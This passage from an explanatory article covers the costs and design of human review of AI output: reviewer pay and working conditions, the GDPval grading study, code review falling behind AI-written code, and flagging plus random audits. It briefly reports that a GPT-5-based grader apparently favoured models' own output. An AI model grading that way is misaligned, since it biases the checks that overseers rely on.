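Setup might add $6,000. Adjudication adds another $7,500 if a senior mathematician at $120 an hour spends 15 minutes on each of 250 disputed solutions that the guidelines don't cover. The whole batch then costs $78,000, or $15.60 per solution.

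The number of reviews per item is the easiest term to cut. If the second reviewer reads only a random tenth of the solutions, and the third reads only those on which the first two disagree, the average falls to 1.115 reviews and the reading costs $33,450. The team can still measure how often its reviewers agree, but most labels depend on one person. That may be acceptable for training data, where a few wrong labels do limited harm, but the saving isn't worth it for the few hundred labels used to measure a judge, because every mistake there distorts the measurement.

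### Published rates and times

Pay varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares offers from platforms that recruit people to train AI. In its data from 4 December 2026, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Advertised rates in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals, and *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for attorneys.

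General work pays far less. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, the "super raters" who check and rewrite Google's AI answers initially earned $28–32 an hour. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports a labelling project that opened at $16. The same 1,075 hours would therefore cost very different amounts:

| Reviewer | Hourly pay | 1,075 hours |
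|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | $16 | $17,200 |
| Google "super rater" | $28–32 | $30,100–34,400 |
| The example above | $60 | $64,500 |
| Attorney | $400 | $430,000 |

These are workers' wages, and a developer who recruits through a platform will usually pay the platform's fee as well.

Six minutes is also optimistic for hard material. The contractors who reviewed code for CriticGPT took a median of about 50 minutes per task. The mathematicians who worked on Hard2Verify took over 500 hours to mark 200 olympiad-level solutions, or about two and a half hours each. At that pace, reviewing the 5,000 solutions would take 12,500 hours and cost $750,000 at $60 an hour.

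### Experts grading whole pieces of work

Expert grading takes even longer when the output is a finished piece of professional work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals in 44 occupations write tasks based on their own jobs. Other experts then compared models' work with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

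Each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

Experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, where a tie set against a win or a loss counts as half an agreement. Graders who picked winners by coin flip would agree 50% of the time. An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, which looks nearly as good as another expert. But if every comparison had one right answer and graders made independent mistakes, these figures would mean that an expert is right about 82% of the time and the automatic grader about 75%. (Some of the disagreement is surely taste, so the assumption of a single right answer is generous.)

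The automatic grader also agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' tendency to favour their own output. They set aside 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for the grader and still recommend human experts.

They also calculated when checking a model's work saves time. An expert who tries the model once, then redoes the task if the result isn't good enough, can expect to spend

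model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task unaided

where w is the share of outputs that are good enough. A review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 in wages, while doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time, so an expert using it would need about 463 minutes, an hour more than without it. With GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, the total falls to about 360 minutes.

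If the model's own time is negligible, reviewing saves time only when w is greater than review time divided by task time. Here that ratio is 109 ÷ 404, or 27%. A current model's w would probably be well above 27% on the same tasks. But even if every output were good enough, the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking each one, so the work could go at most 3.7 times as fast.

The calculation is strict in counting an output as good enough only if it beats the professional's, but it favors the models by leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Other experts rated GPT-5's losing outputs and called about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

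### Pay and working conditions

Companies can lower the cost of review by paying less or allowing less time, and workers report both. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, manages a large group of people who rate answers for Google. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025), which reproduces part of a Guardian report, quotes a rater whose time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes, the rater had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. According to Outlook Business, GlobalLogic later hired new raters through other contractors at $18–22 an hour.

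Fortune (2025) reports that the Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint with the US National Labor Relations Board about GlobalLogic, which the union says has about 1,800 people on this work. The union alleges that the company banned discussion of wages in its online forums and fired an employee for raising the subject. GlobalLogic declined to comment for an article about the raters in The Nation (2025).

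Low pay in this work is not new. Contractors who rated Google's search results earned roughly $10–13 an hour until January 2023, when their pay rose to $14 or $14.50, according to Michigan Public (2023). The Nation cites a 2023 Time investigation that found OpenAI had paid Kenyan contractors less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content.

Better-paid work can be just as insecure. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, ended a project for Meta called Musen that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak. Futurism reports that Mercor then offered workers places on a similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21. In the offer email, Mercor attributed the lower rate to steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours. One contractor who joined the new project described the tasks as nearly identical. Mercor's head of communications calls the claims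 "inaccurate" in VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows a writer who uses the name Katya. ChatGPT had taken over much of her previous work. At Mercor she wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria, and each task took several hours. She enjoyed the work and thought it paid well. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the introductory call was 45 minutes after she signed. She worked until she had to sleep because she was afraid this job would vanish too.

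Mercor also required Katya to install monitoring software. Lawsuits accuse the company of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits' "speculative claims" in a statement reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

These accounts come mostly from a few workers, often anonymous, so they can't show how common such conditions are. The report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity lists unpaid training time and waiting for work among US data workers' complaints. Both lower the workers' real hourly wage.

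Apart from what they mean for the workers, these conditions affect the labels. A reviewer with half the time will check fewer facts, and one who has worked late into the night will miss more. Replacing experienced people also has a price. Cutting pay from $21 to $16 saves $5,375 over 1,075 hours. In the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, workers' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between waves. If a pay cut replaced reviewers at the higher level with newcomers at the lower one, the 10,750 reviews would contain about 800 more wrong verdicts. Each mistake avoided would have cost less than $7. (Practice may not explain the whole rise, so the real loss could be smaller.)

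### When output grows faster than review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where AI sped up the writing of code but not the checking. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the team has accepted). The company put no limit on spending for AI tools. By April 2026, output per active developer had roughly doubled.

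Compared with early 2025, the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the company gave most of the extra work to automatic reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
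| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Over a year, the share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to about 32%. The total number of pull requests also grew 3.1-fold, so the number with no human review grew about ninefold.

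The code didn't visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse. Perhaps the automatic reviewers were good enough, or perhaps the human reviews they replaced had rarely caught anything that would have had to be undone later.

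But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects, service failures, and code that will be hard to maintain. The company's way of labelling AI-written changes may also select for safer ones.

The researchers advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how closely, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. At this company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance.

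Academic conferences can't accept papers without reviewing them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The reason it gave was that AI had made it much easier for people to write papers that solve open problems without understanding them. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had risen from 20,000 to 60,000 in one year.

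STOC's committee therefore limited each author to five papers, made submissions public and ended anonymity. Authors and reviewers can use language models if they disclose it. Each paper needs a 20–30 minute video in which an author explains it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

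The video shifts some of the work of review to the authors. An author who understands the work can record it in an afternoon, while one who doesn't will struggle, and a reviewer may notice within minutes. But the video tests the author's understanding, and a proof can be correct even if its author explains it badly.

Even with the rules, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, slightly above the top of the predicted range. The limit of five papers affects only the most prolific authors, and we can't tell how many submissions there would have been without it. The committee has 99 members. If we assume, for illustration, that each paper has three readers and that members do all the reading, each member would read about 50 papers.

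### Reading only the outputs most likely to be wrong

If people can't read everything, a judge can pick out the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. The judge flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the good ones, so it flags 180 wrong and 980 good. With the same 6 minutes and $60 an hour as before, the two approaches compare like this:

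| | Read everything | Read flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs read | 10,000 | 1,160 |
| Wrong outputs among them | 200 | 180 |
| Errors caught | 160 | 144 |
| Hours | 1,000 | 116 |
| Cost | $60,000 | $6,960 |
| Cost per error caught | $375 | $48 |

Reading only the flagged outputs catches 90% as many errors as reading every output, for about 12% of the cost. The other 16 errors cost $53,040 to find, or $3,315 each.

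Whether they are worth finding depends on what an error costs. As a rule, it pays to review an output when

chance it is wrong × chance the reviewer notices × cost of the error > cost of the review

The expected saving from reviewing a flagged output is 15.5% × 80% of the error's cost, so a $6 review pays if an error costs more than about $48. For an unflagged output, the error would have to cost more than $3,315. By this rule, a hospital might well review every output, while the shop shouldn't review even flagged refunds if it would recover only an $8 fee. The shop reviews them because finding one mistake may let it add a line to the prompt that prevents the same mistake in thousands of later refunds.

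The same rule lets the team set different thresholds for different outputs. It could send a person every refund above $1,000 that the judge scores with less than full confidence, and leave phone cases to the judge.

#### Why rare errors are easy to miss

The comparison assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors in both piles, but they may do worse when errors are scarce. In the full set, only one output in 50 is wrong. A reviewer who has approved 49 in a row will tend to expect the next one to be fine, and people searching for something, such as weapons in X-rayed luggage, miss a larger share of them when they are rare. If the catch rate in the full set fell to 70%, reviewers reading everything would catch 140 errors, fewer than the 144 they would catch by reading only the flagged pile.

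The usual statistics don't show this, because someone who approves all 10,000 outputs without reading them will be right 98% of the time. Planting wrong outputs among the others would expose such a reviewer. It also makes errors more common, which may help reviewers stay alert.

Reviewers who know that the judge has flagged every output they see may start seeing faults in good outputs, or may dismiss the flags because most are false. Mixing in some unflagged outputs, without saying which they are, reduces both problems.

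#### Random audits of the rest

A team that reads only flagged outputs can't tell how many errors the judge misses. In the example, 20 of the 8,840 outputs that the judge passed are wrong, but the team has no way of knowing that there are 20 and not 500. It could keep catching 144 errors a week while a new kind of error, one the judge doesn't recognise, becomes more common among the outputs the judge passes.

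Suppose the team audits a random 500 of the unflagged outputs, which takes 50 hours and costs $3,000. On average, the sample contains about one of the 20 errors, and there is roughly a 40% chance that the reviewers find none. An audit of this size therefore can't confirm that the judge is missing only 20. Even if the reviewers found none, there could be up to about 66 errors among the unflagged outputs, by the rule of three adjusted for errors the reviewers overlook.

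The audit can also reveal a larger problem. If a change of policy left another 200 wrong outputs in the unflagged pile, the audit would find about ten errors instead of the usual one or none. The sample has to be random, because an auditor who picks outputs that look suspicious is repeating the judge's job.

The audit covers 500 of 8,840 items, so each error found in it represents about 18, including those nobody read. A team estimating its total failure rate has to count each audited error as about 18 and add these to the errors from the flagged pile.

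### Using disagreement to choose what to correct

A team without a trained judge can use the model's own inconsistency as the flag. Cai, Chang and Han (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*, did this with a version of GPT-3, in four steps:

1. The model answers each question five times.
2. Software ranks the questions by how much the answers vary.
3. For the 40% with the most variation, a person reads one of the model's solutions and changes, adds or deletes steps.
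4. The model answers again from the corrected steps.

Entropy measures the variation in answers. It is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of attempts that gave each answer. If all five attempts to calculate a refund give $72, the entropy is 0. If three give $80 and two give $72, it is about 0.67, and five different answers give the maximum of about 1.61.

On SingleEq, a set of 508 simple word problems, all five of the model's answers agreed on 369 problems. The model's first answer was wrong on about 8 of these, compared with about 68 of the other 139. A reviewer who read just the problems with any disagreement, 27% of the total, would have seen nearly 90% of the errors. Only a random audit can find errors like the remaining 8 or so, because the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

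Finding an error and fixing it are different, and how much the corrections helped depended on the task:

| Test | One answer | Vote of five | Human correction | Correction and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 85.0% | 89.2% | 92.5% | 94.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.5% | 58.9% | 61.6% | 62.9% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.3% | 76.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 49.2% | 54.4% | 75.4% | 78.4% |
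| Tracking coin flips | 81.4% | 93.2% | 81.4% | 93.2% |

Correcting a step works well when the model has made a calculation error or left out a conversion. It can't fix a solution based on a misreading of the question, where voting among fresh attempts works better. On the coin-flip problems, human correction gave no improvement over voting, which needs no reviewer.

#### The cost model

Cai and colleagues also tried to work out whether the method is worth its cost. They priced one answer from the model at $0.08. A person paid roughly the US minimum wage took 60 seconds to solve a SingleEq problem, costing $0.125, or 30 seconds to correct one, costing $0.0625. The method uses six model answers per problem and a correction on 40% of them:

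6 × $0.08 + 0.4 × $0.0625 = $0.505

The combined system cost four times as much as having a person solve the problem and was about as accurate (94.1% with voting, versus 93.2% for people alone). It was faster, averaging about 17 seconds per problem.

They still prefer the combined system because five users gave it a higher satisfaction score, 90.8 compared with 86.4. Five people's ratings are a weak basis for that choice. The researchers also fitted a standard formula from economics to such ratings, which measures the value of a mix of model and human work:

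value = (amount of model work)^2.05 × (amount of human work)^1.94

With a fixed budget, a formula of this shape is always highest when spending on each input is proportional to its exponent. Here that means about 51% for the model and 49% for people, whatever their prices, so the split would stay the same even if the model became a thousand times cheaper. This insensitivity to price follows from the choice of formula, so a team shouldn't treat it as a finding about review.

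The simple sum is more useful because a team can put in its own prices. If a model answer costs a tenth of a cent (an invented price), the method costs about $0.03 a problem, a quarter of what a person costs. With reviewers at $60 an hour and the model at its 2023 price, it costs $0.68, compared with $1 for a person alone. Reading selectively saves the most when reviewers are expensive and the model is cheap, as is usual when experts review a current model's work.

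### People and models on the same panel

When an output deserves several reviews, the team also has to decide who should do each one. The best recent evidence comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two human reviewers overlapped in only 3.4% of their criticisms, a person and a model in 5.1%, and two models in 20.9%. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct.

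Adding one model to a human panel brings in mostly new points, almost as adding another person would, but each further model repeats more of what the other models said. Three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had picked out, but made only about 46% of the panel's specific criticisms.

Researchers who received AI reviews had a similar impression. The AI conference AAAI added AI reviews to its 2026 review process, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of survey respondents found them useful. But 49.4% thought the AI reviews overlooked points a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8% changed their assessment of a paper because of them.

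Reviewers of a scientific paper can criticise dozens of things, so we should expect little overlap between their comments. Reviewers of a refund mostly answer one question, so a second opinion will usually match the first. The result therefore applies better to long outputs, such as a research summary or a large code change, than to refunds. A team that can afford three reviews of a long output would probably learn more from two people and a model than from one person and two models.
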